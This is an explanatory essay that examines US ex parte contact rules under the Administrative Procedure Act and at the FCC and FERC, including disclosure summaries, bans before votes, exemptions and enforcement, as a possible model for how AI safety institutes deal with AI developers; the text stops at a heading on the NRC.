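# Ex parte contact rules as a model for AI regulators' dealings with developers

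## What an ex parte contact is and why regulators restrict it

Ex parte rules govern private communications between officials making a decision and people with a stake in it. The Latin phrase means "from one side". Regulators borrowed the term from the courts, where it describes one party to a lawsuit talking to the judge without the other.

A dinner in Washington in 1981 shows the kind of contact the rules cover. The Federal Labor Relations Authority, which rules on disputes between the US government and its employees' unions, was deciding whether to strip the air traffic controllers' union of its right to represent workers after an illegal strike. On 21 September Albert Shanker, president of the American Federation of Teachers, invited his friend Mr Applewhaite, a member of the Authority, to dinner. They talked mostly about other things, but in the last fifteen minutes they discussed how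 to discipline a striking public-sector union, with none of the lawyers arguing the case there to respond. Shanker later conceded that he had wanted the dinner because he felt strongly about the case and wished to give Applewhaite his views directly.

The dinner had no effect on the case, according to the federal appeals court's 1982 opinion, published by Justia. Shanker made no threats or promises, and the Authority ruled against the union he had spoken up for. But establishing this took an FBI investigation and a special evidentiary hearing.

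An ex parte contact is a communication between an official and an outside party about the merits of a pending decision, made off the public record and without reasonable prior notice to the other parties. "The merits" means the substance of what the official has to decide, rather than matters such as the timetable. The contact can take place by letter, by phone or over dinner, and it need not be corrupt.

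### Three settings

How much harm a private conversation can do depends on what the agency is doing at the time.

In an adjudication, the agency makes a decision about named parties, such as granting a licence or imposing a penalty. American law defines adjudication broadly. In the US Code, a "license" includes any agency permit, certificate, approval or registration, and licensing includes suspending one or attaching conditions to it. Adjudication is the setting most like a lawsuit. Two companies may want the same licence, and if one speaks privately with the decision-maker, the other never hears its argument.

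Informal rulemaking produces a general rule. Under section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies make decisions, the agency publishes a proposal, takes written comments and issues the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose. The agency works more like a legislature here, and there may be hundreds of interested groups and no opposing sides. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, concedes that the term "ex parte" does not entirely fit this setting and uses it only because it is the common term.

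Much of the contact between agencies and industry happens when no decision is pending. Officials need to know how a technology works and what is coming next, and the companies are often the ones who can tell them. The Senate Committee on Government Operations sought to protect these conversations in *Government in the Sunshine Act* (1975), its report on the bill that created the modern ban, because it did not want to cut agencies off from general information about the industries they regulate. The committee also recognized that a company might use a "background discussion" to influence a case indirectly, and it advised officials to treat a communication as ex parte when in doubt.

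An ongoing conversation can move from one of these settings to another. Talking about reactor design or model testing may be harmless until the company applies for a licence, when the same discussion may touch on the merits of a case.

### What the statute requires

Before 1976 the Administrative Procedure Act had only a narrow rule on private contacts. The official presiding over a hearing could not consult anyone on a "fact in issue" without notice to all the parties. The rule did not cover the commissioners who made the final decision, and courts had to rely on constitutional standards to overturn a decision because of a private contact. Congress closed the gap in the *Government in the Sunshine Act* (1976), a law mostly about opening agency meetings to the public. Its provisions on private contacts are still in force.

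Section 551(14) of title 5 of the US Code defines an ex parte communication as an oral or written communication that is not on the public record and of which the parties have had no reasonable prior notice. A communication that meets only one of these conditions does not count, and neither does a request for a status report. By the Senate committee's reading, someone who writes to a commissioner about a case and files a copy in the public record at the same time has not broken the rule, but someone who sends the letter to the commissioner alone has, even if the commissioner files it later.

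Section 557(d) of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the Office of the Federal Register, bars any "interested person" outside the agency from communicating ex parte on the merits with the agency's members, an administrative law judge, or any employee who is or may reasonably be expected to be involved in the decision. An outsider also may not knowingly get someone else to do it, and those officials may not start such a conversation themselves.

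The Senate committee meant "interested person" to cover anyone whose interest in the case is greater than the general public's, including competitors, public officials and non-profit groups. The appeals court held that the term covered Shanker even though he was not a party to the controllers' case. On the agency's side, the rule covers people involved in the decision, which excludes a staff lawyer who is only arguing the case.

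The ban starts no later than when the agency gives notice of a hearing, and the agency can choose an earlier date. If someone learns beforehand that the notice is coming, the ban applies to them from then on.

If a prohibited contact happens anyway, the official must put on the public record any written communication, a memorandum of the substance of any oral one, and whatever was said or written in reply. This applies even if he did nothing to invite the contact. According to the committee, disclosure is meant to tell the other side what was said and give it a chance to answer.

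Penalties are discretionary. If a party knowingly breaks the rule, the presiding official may require it to show cause why it should not lose its claim, and an amendment to section 556(d) allows the agency to treat the violation as sufficient grounds for deciding against that party. Either step must be consistent with "the interests of justice". The committee suggested that a person claiming an old-age benefit might keep the claim despite a violation, but that an agency choosing between two about equally good applicants for a licence may rule against the one who privately approached its head. It expected such rulings to be rare. For an accidental contact, the remedy is disclosure, or a new record if the contact has spoiled the old one.

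These restrictions apply only to formal proceedings, meaning adjudications and trial-like rulemakings that a statute requires the agency to decide on the record after a hearing. If Congress has not required an on-the-record hearing for a particular licence or other approval, section 557(d) does not restrict private contacts about it, although the agency may adopt its own rule.

The statute sets no comparable limit for informal rulemaking. Section 553 requires agencies to take comments but does not address private meetings. ACUS has advised against a general ban since 1977, arguing that a ban would undermine a procedure meant to be flexible. Its 2014 recommendation noted that face-to-face meetings can be more candid than written comments and may be the only way to get sensitive information the agency needs. ACUS also warned that such meetings can give some groups more access than others and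 lead officials to rely on information that nobody else has had the chance to check.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) recommended treating private contacts differently at each stage of a rulemaking. Before an agency publishes a proposal, ACUS wants no restrictions on these contacts, and a 1995 Clinton administration memorandum had already told agencies to remove most of their existing restrictions. After publication, ACUS wants the agency to disclose each meeting, who took part and what they said. Agencies differ in which of these recommendations they have adopted. The Federal Communications Commission allows many private meetings if a summary is published, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission bar private contacts in contested cases.

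The ban in section 557(d) is aimed at outsiders, but unfairness can also arise inside an agency, because the same body can investigate a company, bring the case against it and then decide who is right. Section 554(d), also in the National Archives text, requires a separation of functions. An employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not take part in deciding it or advise those who do, except as a witness or as counsel in public proceedings. A federal appeals court, in *Grolier Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission*, described the provision as an effort to minimise the unfairness of putting these jobs in one agency. *Separation of Functions* (1984), a legal article, gives its purpose as protecting the independence and objectivity of the people who decide.

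Section 554(d) has large exceptions. It does not apply to applications for initial licences, to proceedings on the rates, facilities or practices of public utilities and carriers, or to the heads of the agency. So the statute allows the staff who examined a company's first licence application to advise the officials who will grant or refuse it.

### Fairness, the record and capture

The court in the controllers' case found two interests behind the duty to disclose. One is fairness to the other parties, who can respond effectively only if they know what the decision-maker has heard. The other is openness. When the law requires a decision on the record, secret conversations look improper even if they have no effect. Openness also matters for judicial review, because a court reviews an agency's decision by looking at the decisional record, the material on which the agency may base it. If the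 argument that settled the matter was made over dinner, judges and members of the public who read the record won't see the real basis for the decision.

An agency could hear every party in public, write everything down and still favour the companies it regulates year after year. People who propose ex parte rules for new regulators often hope the rules will also prevent this favouritism. They may be right, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

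Regulators who restrict ex parte contacts hope to prevent what is usually called regulatory capture. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines this as regulation that consistently or repeatedly favours the industry it covers over the public interest, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". The last condition excludes rules that suit an industry by coincidence, by the regulator's mistake, or because they are good rules that happen to help incumbents.

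Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence makes regulation worse than it should be but still better for the public than no regulation. They call it strong when the public would be better served by scrapping the regulation, or by replacing both the policy and the agency. In the closing pages of the same book, they say they suspect that most regulatory systems are weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common. The distinction matters because a disclosure rule is a plausible remedy for a regulator that mostly works but a poor one for a regulator that does more harm than good.

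Carpenter and Moss say that proof of capture requires an account of the public interest that others can dispute, a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry, and action by the industry that was meant to cause the shift and could plausibly have done so. Few claims of capture meet this standard. Scholars have long quoted an 1892 letter as evidence of capture. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had set up the Interstate Commerce Commission, predicting that such a commission would take the railroads' view more as it got older. As Carpenter and Moss point out, the letter doesn't show that the Commission did what Olney predicted. Similarly, a list of private meetings can show who had access, but not whether policy moved as a result.

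The public interest is the hardest of the three to define. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests defining it by the statutes Congress has passed, so that capture means policy shifted away from a law's purpose. This gives researchers a standard to measure against, but it helps little where no statute exists yet.

One reason to expect capture is that regulators depend on companies for information. Von Knebel's policy brief on AI regulation, *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, describes how a company can bury officials in complex material or share only the evidence that helps its case. Officials who have neither the staff to check the claims nor anyone else to ask end up deciding on the industry's data, which von Knebel calls information capture. Under Carpenter and Moss's stricter definition, this dependence would count as capture only if the company used it on purpose to move policy. But dependence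 makes such deliberate influence easier to exert and harder to detect.

Cutting off contact would not solve the problem, since the regulator would then know even less. Reiss (2014) goes further and argues that "capture" is not a useful label for close relations between industry and regulator, because it condemns them in advance and hides the benefits of industry's input. That argument does not seem to justify dropping the concept, since Carpenter and Moss's definition does not treat closeness as capture, but it is a fair warning against counting every meeting as a harm.

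### Why the comparison with AI arises

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually with the developers' cooperation and often without power to regulate. Some of its most useful work is testing models before their public release. This may require access to the unreleased model, details of how it was built and the results of the developer's own safety tests, much of it secret from competitors and the public. The institute therefore depends for its evidence on the companies whose products it judges, and outsiders have little means of checking what passed between them. Older regulators have faced the same difficulty, so their rules on private contacts are worth studying. However, an institute that issues no licences and holds no hearings has no parties or formal proceedings in the statute's sense, so section 557(d) would not restrict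 its conversations with developers. Applying ex parte rules to such an institute is an analogy, and it is strongest where the institute's findings feed into a decision, such as a regulator's choice to approve or restrict a model.

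## The FCC rule: meetings allowed if a summary is published

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates broadcasting, telephone networks, satellites and the private use of radio spectrum in the United States. Companies and campaign groups regularly meet its commissioners and staff to argue about rules it has proposed. They may do this in private, but they must file a summary in the docket, the public file of the proceeding, usually within two business days.

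The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require summaries of these meetings to be published. The FCC adopted its rules for the meetings after a federal appeals court, in *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), criticized the agency's unrecorded contacts. The FCC tightened the rules in a 2011 order, *Amendment of the Commission's Ex Parte Rules and Other Procedural Rules*, most of which is still in force.

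### What the rules cover

The rules are sections 1.1200 to 1.1216 of title 47 of the Code of Federal Regulations (full text as of August 2026 on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations). They apply to a "presentation", meaning a communication directed to the merits or outcome of a proceeding, including any documents shown at a meeting. A written presentation is ex parte if the sender does not formally send the parties a copy. An oral one is ex parte if the other parties had no advance notice and no chance to attend.

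Casual remarks and questions about when a decision is likely don't count as presentations. According to an FCC guide for members of Congress, a letter complaining that an application has been pending too long is only a status inquiry, but it becomes a presentation if it asks for a decision by the end of the year or mentions that the applicant has business arrangements that need prompt action. A neutral request for an update is also a presentation if the applicant's "fact sheet" is attached.

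The rules cover presentations to "decision-making personnel", meaning any commissioner, officer or employee who is involved in formulating the decision or may reasonably be expected to be. This is close to the test in section 557(d). The FCC's definition includes the ordinary staff of a bureau that prepares or reviews the decision, but not staff the agency has assigned to a separate team to argue the case.

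### Three classes of proceeding

In an exempt proceeding, anyone may speak privately to FCC officials, and nobody has to report it. Most of these proceedings are at an early stage. One example is a notice of inquiry, which the FCC uses to gather information before it proposes anything. Another is an outsider's petition for a new rule.

Once the FCC publishes a proposed rule, the proceeding becomes permit-but-disclose, which means private contacts remain legal but the presenter must file a summary. *Permit-but-disclose proceedings* (eCFR, section 1.1206) lists several other kinds of case in this class, including investigations of a telephone company's tariffs and requests for a declaratory ruling, which is a formal statement of how the law applies.

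Any proceeding not on one of the other two lists is restricted. eCFR's *Restricted proceedings* reproduces section 1.1208, which prohibits ex parte presentations in these proceedings unless an exemption applies. A contested application for a radio station licence is a typical case. An official who receives a prohibited call must tell the caller that it isn't allowed, end the conversation and report it to the FCC's General Counsel, who notifies the parties if the call broke the rules. The material goes into a public file kept alongside the record, and officials may consider it only if they add it to the record and tell the parties.

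The ban has a large gap, because a contact is ex parte only if there is another party to leave out. An applicant whom nobody has opposed is the sole party and may talk to the FCC freely, without filing anything. This ends when an opponent files an objection and serves it on the applicant. Rulemakings don't have this gap, because the FCC treats the general public as a party.

The FCC and its staff can also change the rules for a particular proceeding, for example by treating a restricted case as permit-but-disclose if it mainly raises questions of broad policy. In August 2025, the FCC's order *Expediting Initial Processing of Satellite and Earth Station Applications* made permit-but-disclose the normal status for a whole category, satellite and earth station applications, which had been restricted by default. In a draft, the FCC described the change as removing a routine burden in licensing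 reviews. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Adopts New Satellite Licensing Reforms* reported it as a gain in transparency. Both descriptions seem too simple, because an applicant can now discuss a contested application without inviting its opponents, who get a summary afterwards instead of attending. The notes to the rules show no later amendment as of August 2026.

### The exemptions

Section 1.1204(a), in eCFR's *Exempt ex parte presentations and proceedings*, exempts a dozen kinds of communication from the bans and the ordinary disclosure duties, regardless of the class of proceeding. Some of these exemptions have their own disclosure conditions.

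The security exemption covers military and foreign affairs functions and classified information, and it has no such condition. In an emergency that endangers life or threatens a substantial loss of property, people may contact the FCC at once, but staff must promptly put the communication or a summary in the record. Another exemption protects individuals who speak under a promise of confidentiality because they could face reprisals.

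Other federal agencies may speak privately with the FCC about matters over which they share jurisdiction. If the FCC relies on new facts from such a conversation, it must disclose them by the time it releases its decision. If the other agency objects to disclosure, the FCC must disregard the information unless another exemption, such as the one for foreign affairs, allows the FCC to keep it secret.

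In the 2011 proceeding, Michael Marcus, a spectrum consultant, asked the FCC to narrow this exemption. The FCC shares responsibility for spectrum with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, and Marcus was concerned about papers that this agency receives from companies and forwards to the FCC. The FCC refused, saying that disclosing every contact between agencies could interfere with the other agency's work and delay decisions.

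Staff may also ask an outside party for evidence or clarification, even in a restricted case, unless the FCC has set the case for a hearing. The party can answer privately but must still give any new information to the other parties or file it in the docket. Meetings held at the staff's request are not exempt from disclosure. Some people apparently believed they were, and the FCC corrected them in its proposal *Amendment of the Commission's Ex Parte Rules and Other Procedural Rules* (2010).

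Under this exemption, staff can waive disclosure if it would interfere with an investigation, and the parties do not have to disclose their views on how to settle a case. The FCC acknowledged that people could use settlement talks to argue the merits in private. It warned against this but left the provision unchanged because nobody had commented on it.

### From the meeting to the docket

If a telephone company's lawyers meet a commissioner's adviser on a Tuesday to argue against a proposed rule, the company has until the end of Thursday, Eastern Time, to file a memorandum. The adviser doesn't have to file anything. For a Friday meeting, the company's deadline is the end of the following Tuesday.

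The memorandum must name everyone who took part and summarize the data and arguments the lawyers presented. A list of topics is not enough, and the rule's text in the eCFR generally requires more than one or two sentences. Under the 2011 order, someone who was not at the meeting should be able to learn from the summary what facts and arguments the presenter offered and the support for them. If the lawyers repeated points from the company's earlier filings, the memorandum can cite the relevant pages or paragraphs instead. Any slides or handouts also go into the docket.

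The company files all this electronically in a searchable format and sends a copy to the officials who attended the meeting. The officials can ask for corrections. Views sent by email also have to go into the docket, as the FCC reminds readers on the drafts it publishes before its meetings.

If the memorandum contains trade secrets or other confidential material, the company asks the FCC to withhold that material from the public. It files the full version on paper and a redacted version electronically. Outsiders can see that the meeting took place, who attended and whatever the company has not redacted.

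The FCC's Secretary publishes lists of new filings, generally at least twice a week. *Ex Parte Presentations and Post-Reply Comment Period Filing In Permit-But-Disclosure Proceedings* (2026) lists seven filers for 29 July 2026, including the trade association CTIA, the American Bankers Association and a national group of amateur radio operators. None of the seven asked for confidentiality. Each entry gives the docket and the offices the filer addressed.

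The yearly number of these filings is harder to establish. In *Information Collections Being Submitted for Review and Approval* (2025), a notice required by the law on government paperwork, the FCC put the total at 34,500 from 11,500 filers, at 45 minutes per filing. That is exactly three filings per filer, so it looks like a rough estimate rather than a count. Cole (2026), in *Top Groups Lobbying The FCC*, reported that lobbying groups contacted the agency almost 140 times in April 2026, whereas the FCC's estimate would mean nearly that many filings every working day. Cole's figure covers only lobbying groups, and a single daily list is a small sample, but together they suggest that the official estimate is much too high.

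### The week before a vote

About a week before each public meeting, the FCC releases a Sunshine Agenda listing the items the commissioners will vote on. From the next day, nobody may make a presentation about those items to decision-makers, even with the other parties present. This "period of repose", as the FCC calls it, normally lasts until the agency releases the text of its decision. According to the FCC's *Notice of Prohibited Presentation* (2026), the agency released the agenda for its 22 July 2026 meeting on 15 July and the text of a decision on spectrum on 24 July, so the ban on that item lasted more than a week.

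The exemptions still apply during this period, and members of Congress are free of the ban altogether. Staff can therefore go on asking companies for information. The deadlines get shorter as the vote approaches:

| When the presentation takes place | Summary due | Written replies due |
|---|---|---|
| Before the day the agenda comes out | Within two business days | No special deadline |
| On the day the agenda comes out | Next business day | Within two business days of the presentation |
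| During the ban, under an exemption | Same day | Next business day after the presentation |

The exemption for staff requests was controversial in 2011. Media Access Project, a public-interest law group, told the FCC that contacts during the ban had become increasingly common, and it wanted to stop outsiders from seeking invitations. The National Association of Broadcasters and a group of state consumer advocates agreed. Qwest, a telephone company, replied that this would keep officials from getting information they might need. An association of rural telephone companies said these late conversations are often the most revealing because they show where the FCC thinks the record has gaps. The FCC kept the exemption, asked its staff to limit such contacts to what the decision required, and allowed opponents to reply in writing.

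The ban also applies only to items on a meeting agenda. Commissioners can instead vote on an item "on circulation", without discussing it at a public meeting. Marcus, writing for the advocacy group Public Knowledge in 2011, said commissioners were by then deciding most rulemakings this way.

### Why the FCC changed the rule in 2011

Before 2011 a presenter had to file a notice only after saying something that was not already in its written comments. The FCC explained in its 2010 proposal that other parties might therefore never learn that a meeting had taken place. Many of the notices that people did file contained only a sentence or two, stating that a company had discussed the proceeding consistently with its earlier filings but not what it had argued. In 1997 the FCC had considered requiring fuller notices but decided to enforce the existing rule instead. Three years later it had to remind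 the public what that rule required.

The new proposal would require a notice after every oral presentation. AT&T objected that summarizing old arguments would be repetitive and burdensome. Sprint supported references to earlier filings but thought requiring page and paragraph numbers would be impractical and expensive. Qwest did not oppose the change but saw no evidence of widespread violations and suggested that enforcing the existing rule consistently might work just as well. An association of local government telecommunications officials called the burden minimal and said better notices would particularly help organizations with few resources.

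Several critics wanted the FCC to go further and record the meetings. Public Knowledge and the Consumer Federation of America proposed that each commissioner and bureau choose every year whether to ban private oral presentations, record them, or have an FCC employee from outside the meeting write them up. The broadcasters' association said that recordings would inhibit the free flow of information, and AT&T said that storing and retrieving them would be a problem.

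The FCC adopted its own proposal. It rejected recordings as impractical and the annual choice because companies would face different rules in different offices. Some had pointed out that there were few complaints, usually no more than one or two a year. The FCC answered that outsiders can hardly complain about meetings they don't know took place, and they can't know unless the rules require a notice of every meeting. This is a good argument for the reform, though it doesn't show how common violations were.

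### The lobbyist writes the summary

The 2011 order left the presenter responsible for writing the summary. Marcus told the FCC that it was the only federal agency to rely solely on outside parties for this. At the Federal Election Commission, the commissioner or aide who hears the argument has to write it up. In his article for Public Knowledge, Marcus called the FCC's arrangement "a basic conflict of interest", because a company, unlike officials, has an incentive to keep its opponents uninformed.

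The FCC gave several reasons for continuing to have the parties write the summaries. It said they were better placed to summarize their own complex legal and technical arguments, and that it had no obvious procedure for settling disputes over a summary written by staff. Writing summaries would also take staff time away from analysing the issues. A committee of communications lawyers added that the extra work could make staff less willing to meet the public. Marcus answered that staff could attach the company's handout, state whether it was a fair account of the meeting, and add anything it left out.

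Qwest argued that companies already have a reason to file complete notices, because the FCC can then rely on those notices when it decides in their favour. This is plausible for arguments a company is glad to defend in public, but less convincing for claims a rival could easily rebut, which a company might prefer to make only in the meeting. Staff who attended can ask for a correction, but an outsider who reads the memorandum cannot tell that something is missing.

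The rule's wording leaves another gap, because section 1.1206 permits presentations "to or from" decision-makers but requires disclosure only of presentations made to them. If an adviser hints at a compromise the commissioner would accept, that wording does not require the company to include the hint in its memorandum. Section 557(d) is stricter. When a prohibited contact occurs in a formal proceeding, the official's reply must go on the record too.

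### Hidden clients

The names of the people at a meeting may not reveal who is paying for the argument. In 2011 the FCC considered requiring presenters to identify the interests behind them. Free Press, a media advocacy group, wanted grassroots and single-issue organizations to name any backer who gave more than a set amount. Verizon suggested using a federal appeals court's rule, which requires a company to name its parent companies and any publicly held company that owns at least 10% of it. AT&T said the burden would outweigh the benefit. Broadcasters and rural telephone companies opposed making trade associations disclose information about every member.

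The FCC agreed that some form of disclosure would serve the public interest, but it asked for more comments instead of adopting a rule. It asked, among other things, what to do when an organization files a comment that someone else wrote or paid for. The ex parte rules in force in August 2026, as CustomsMobile reproduces them, still do not require anyone to name clients or funders.

### Enforcement

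The FCC can admonish or fine a party that breaks the rules, dismiss its claim, or disqualify it from the proceeding. The 2011 order gave the agency's Enforcement Bureau the power to impose the fines. The FCC declined to make disqualification routine, saying it would lose useful information. Marcus complained that he had asked the agency only to bar repeat offenders from oral presentations for a time, while still letting them file in writing.

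An FCC list of actions on alleged violations has 27 entries between August 2010 and March 2025. Most are letters or public notices. One is a consent decree, a negotiated settlement, and none is labelled as a fine. There are no entries between April 2015 and May 2024, although the list may not be complete. The list includes notices of prohibited presentations from January 2011, so Marcus exaggerated in claiming, early that year, that the General Counsel's office had not found a violation in more than thirty years.

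The 2013 consent decree was with the Alaska Railroad Corporation, which the state of Alaska owns. The FCC had written to the railroad a year earlier because, according to Marcus's blog, Marcus Spectrum, a railroad employee had emailed attachments to an FCC staff member. The broadcaster Cumulus was treated more leniently. After the FCC ordered one of its stations off the air, Cumulus used its website to ask listeners to email the commissioners, even though the case was restricted. Radio World reported that the FCC admonished Cumulus but did not fine it, and saw no reason to consider dismissing its licence renewal application.

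More recent notices deal mainly with people who filed comments during the ban before a vote. The FCC's *Notice of Prohibited Presentations* (2025) lists about 70 filers, most of them private individuals. The electronic filing system had shown them a warning but let them continue, and the FCC kept their comments out of the official record. Another notice (FCC, 2026) names a company and a trade association of creditors' lawyers. But these filers broke the rule on a public website, where anyone could see what they had written and when. A lobbyist who telephones an adviser and files nothing is much harder to catch, and we can't tell from the small number of recorded cases how often that happens.

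## The FERC and NRC rules: contacts barred while a case is contested

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale electricity sales, interstate pipelines and most of the hydroelectric dams that the US government does not own. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects nuclear reactors. Much of their work is deciding whether a company may build or run something at a particular place, often over the objections of neighbours, rivals or environmental groups. In these cases both agencies forbid private argument with the people who decide the case, unlike the FCC's permit-but-disclose approach to rulemakings, which allows such contacts if they are disclosed.

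FERC and the NRC also need constant technical contact with the companies they regulate, and each has drawn its ban narrowly enough to allow that contact. FERC mainly limits when the ban applies, while the NRC mainly limits which officials it covers.

### When a FERC case becomes contested

FERC adopted its present rule, Rule 2201, in 1999. Until then, oil pipelines had their own rule, inherited from the Interstate Commerce Commission, and a general rule covered everyone else. According to FERC's *Regulations Governing Off-the-Record Communications* (Order 607, 1999), interpretations of these rules had caused great confusion. The general rule also did not expressly cover conversations that FERC staff started.

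The new rule bans "off-the-record communications", FERC's term for ex parte contacts, between a decisional employee and someone outside the agency. A letter or email is on the record only if the sender files it and sends it to the parties. A conversation is on the record only if the parties have reasonable notice and a chance to take part, in person or by telephone. FERC first proposed requiring only notice, but commenters persuaded it to add the chance to take part.

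The ban applies only in a "contested on-the-record proceeding", as defined in eCFR's *Rules governing off-the-record communications* (August 2026 text). A company's application for a licence to run a dam doesn't start the ban by itself. People with an interest in the dam can ask to intervene, which makes them parties, and the ban begins when one of them files an intervention that disputes a material issue of fact, law or policy. An angling group that accepts the dam but wants more water released for fish has contested the case, while a group that intervenes only to receive copies of the documents has not.

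Other cases become contested without an intervention. The ban starts on the day FERC receives a complaint against a company or, if FERC opens the case itself, on the date of the opening order. The ban ends when FERC has issued its final order and the time for asking it to reconsider has passed, or earlier if the parties settle their dispute.

If someone then takes FERC to court, the parties may speak privately to its staff again until the court sends the case back. A group of oil and gas producers, the Indicated Shippers, objected that companies could use this period to influence what FERC did next. FERC answered that its record is closed during an appeal, and that any new decision would have to be based on that record or on material added while the ban was in force.

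Several commenters wanted the ban to start with the application and lapse if nobody objected by the deadline. FERC refused because its staff may need to call an applicant to complete a defective filing. This leaves a period in which the applicant can discuss the merits privately and nobody has to disclose it.

FERC also does not apply the rule to talks held before an application is filed, reasoning that no proceeding exists yet. One commenter wanted FERC to limit these talks to procedure and precedent and to require their disclosure. FERC preferred to encourage the people involved to agree voluntarily on how they would communicate. It acknowledged, however, that the Administrative Procedure Act applies the ban earlier if the agency already knows it will set the matter for a hearing.

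The Interior Department, which often takes part in dam cases, asked FERC to announce when the ban began in each case. FERC declined in Order 607-A, its response to requests for changes (Federal Register, 2000). It said that anyone can read an intervention to see whether it disputes something, and that anyone in doubt can communicate on the record.

### Who and what the FERC ban covers

FERC's decisional employees include commissioners, their personal staff, judges and anyone else likely to be involved in the decision. FERC also counts its environmental staff and the directors of its technical offices when they work on a case, as well as outside contractors, including those an applicant pays to write the environmental analysis under FERC's direction. One commenter argued that applicants needed to speak to these contractors in confidence, but FERC disagreed because the contractors do the work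 of its own staff.

FERC can assign other employees to argue a case as its trial staff. A company may talk to them privately, but Rule 2202, the separation-of-functions rule, prevents them from advising on the decision.

The ban covers any communication "relevant to the merits", which FERC defines as one that could affect the outcome, influence a decision on any issue in the case, or merely provide an opportunity to influence one. A question about procedure is allowed unless it implies a preference for one side.

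Several kinds of contact fall outside the rule altogether:

- comments and meetings on informal rulemakings
- FERC's investigations of possible violations, until it opens a formal proceeding
- cases with no parties, or in which no party disputes a material issue
- general discussions about an industry that do not touch the merits of a particular case
- talks about complying with an existing order, if compliance is not at issue in a current proceeding

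The exclusion for compliance has the least certain boundary. In an example from FERC, a licensed company is having difficulty meeting a condition of its licence while other parties are asking FERC to reconsider the licence on unrelated grounds. The company may talk privately to staff about how to meet the condition. But the company and staff must discuss on the record whether the condition is necessary at all, because that is a question about the merits.

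The Interior Department and the Indicated Shippers complained that the company and the staff would decide for themselves which kind of conversation they were having. FERC answered that it had to rely on its staff's professional judgement. That may be unavoidable, but an opponent cannot challenge the judgement without knowing that the conversation took place.

### Where FERC files a private contact

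A decisional employee who makes or receives a prohibited communication must promptly give it to the Secretary of FERC, or write a summary if it was oral. At the FCC, the lobbyist writes the summary.

The Secretary puts a prohibited communication in a public file attached to the case but separate from the decisional record. If the communication was written, the Secretary tells the sender to give all the parties a copy. FERC will not consider the communication unless it orders otherwise. The parties may reply, and may ask FERC to add both the communication and their reply to the record. FERC said in 1999 that it would agree only when fairness required it.

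Most exempt communications go into the decisional record, where anyone may respond to them. FERC can therefore rely on these communications when it decides a case, but it ordinarily cannot rely on prohibited ones.

At least every 14 days, FERC's Secretary publishes a list of both kinds of communication. For a prohibited communication, the list gives the sender, the date FERC received it and the docket number. *Regulations Governing Off-the-Record Communications; Public Notice* (2001) is an early example, and a 2026 notice shows that FERC still publishes the lists under the same docket number.

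The Edison Electric Institute, which represents electric utilities, thought 14 days could be too slow in urgent cases and wanted FERC to notify each party directly. FERC replied in Order 607-A that documents appear in the electronic docket as soon as its staff process them, so concerned parties can check there.

The Indicated Shippers wanted the list to name the official who received each communication, in case a party wanted to seek that official's removal from the case. FERC thought this unnecessary, since the document would usually name the recipient and the remedy for a prohibited contact was to ignore it. That remedy works well for evidence, which FERC can leave out of its reasoning, but it is less convincing for arguments, because an official can't be sure of disregarding one he has already heard.

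As under the statute, a party that knowingly breaks the rule may lose its claim. FERC can also temporarily or permanently bar the individual responsible, such as a lawyer, from appearing before it. FERC employees who knowingly break the rule face discipline, ranging from admonishment to dismissal under the agency's general standards.

The Indicated Shippers thought the proposed penalties were disproportionate and feared they might discourage people from contacting FERC. Sempra, an energy company, was more concerned about FERC's staff. It warned that exposing them to recriminations over private conversations might have a chilling effect, and it suggested making more use of notice and disclosure. FERC predicted in its reply to Sempra that clearer rules would improve communication.

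### Exemptions for emergencies and national security

Rule 2201 exempts eight kinds of communication, including letters from elected officials who are not parties, contacts with landowners whose property a project would use or adjoin, and discussions that help FERC prepare an environmental analysis. All the parties can also agree in writing to allow private contacts, if FERC approves. The exemptions ordinarily do not apply to the judge presiding over a trial-type hearing.

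Southern Company Services, part of a large utility group, challenged the exemption for other government agencies, arguing that the Administrative Procedure Act did not allow FERC to exempt agencies with an interest in the outcome. FERC relied on the air traffic controllers' case, in which the appeals court described the statute as a set of "common-sense guidelines". FERC reasoned that disclosure would protect the parties, and it refused to extend the exemption to agencies that were parties.

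The emergency exemption lets a company call FERC at once, even about a matter in dispute. While drafting it, FERC asked whether a recent spike in Midwestern electricity prices should count as an emergency. The Indicated Shippers argued that it was hard to say when a bad economic situation became an emergency, and that modern communications left time to send a message to the other parties anyway. The 1999 rule did not settle whether the price spike qualified.

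FERC accepted this in 2000 and limited the exemption to physical emergencies that injure or threaten people, property or the environment. Its examples include protecting the electricity grid and restoring water for fish when a pipe is blocked. It also extended the exemption to calls its own staff make, since an engineer might otherwise break the rule by telephoning a dam operator about dangerous water levels. The communication, or a summary of it, must still go promptly into the public decisional record.

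FERC added the exemption for national security through Order 623, issued on 21 December 2001, a little over three months after the attacks of 11 September. FERC says the order was meant to let it deal quickly with security issues in pending cases and keep sensitive information confidential.

A company in a contested pipeline case can warn FERC, without telling its opponents beforehand, that part of the proposed route would be easy to attack. FERC then promptly puts the written warning, or a summary of a spoken one, in a non-public decisional file. Parties who sign a non-disclosure agreement may read it, and their replies go into the same file and remain confidential. If FERC finds no sensitive security information in the communication, it moves the material to the ordinary decisional file.

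The opponents therefore keep their chance to answer, which they would not necessarily have under the FCC's security exemption. The public loses more, because FERC must list exempt communications every 14 days only if they go into the public record, so the rule does not require it to reveal that a security communication took place. If a campaign group has signed the agreement, its lawyers may also know of an important argument that they can't discuss with the group's members or with outside experts who have not signed.

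A smaller difficulty is that the exemption covers a communication "from any person", and FERC's definition of "person" excludes its own employees. The exemption clearly lets a company warn FERC, but it is less clear that staff may reply in private on the merits. Even so, the non-public file is a working compromise between secrecy and the right to answer, so it is a natural candidate to adapt for secret tests of AI models.

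### The NRC's ban covers the judges, not the engineers

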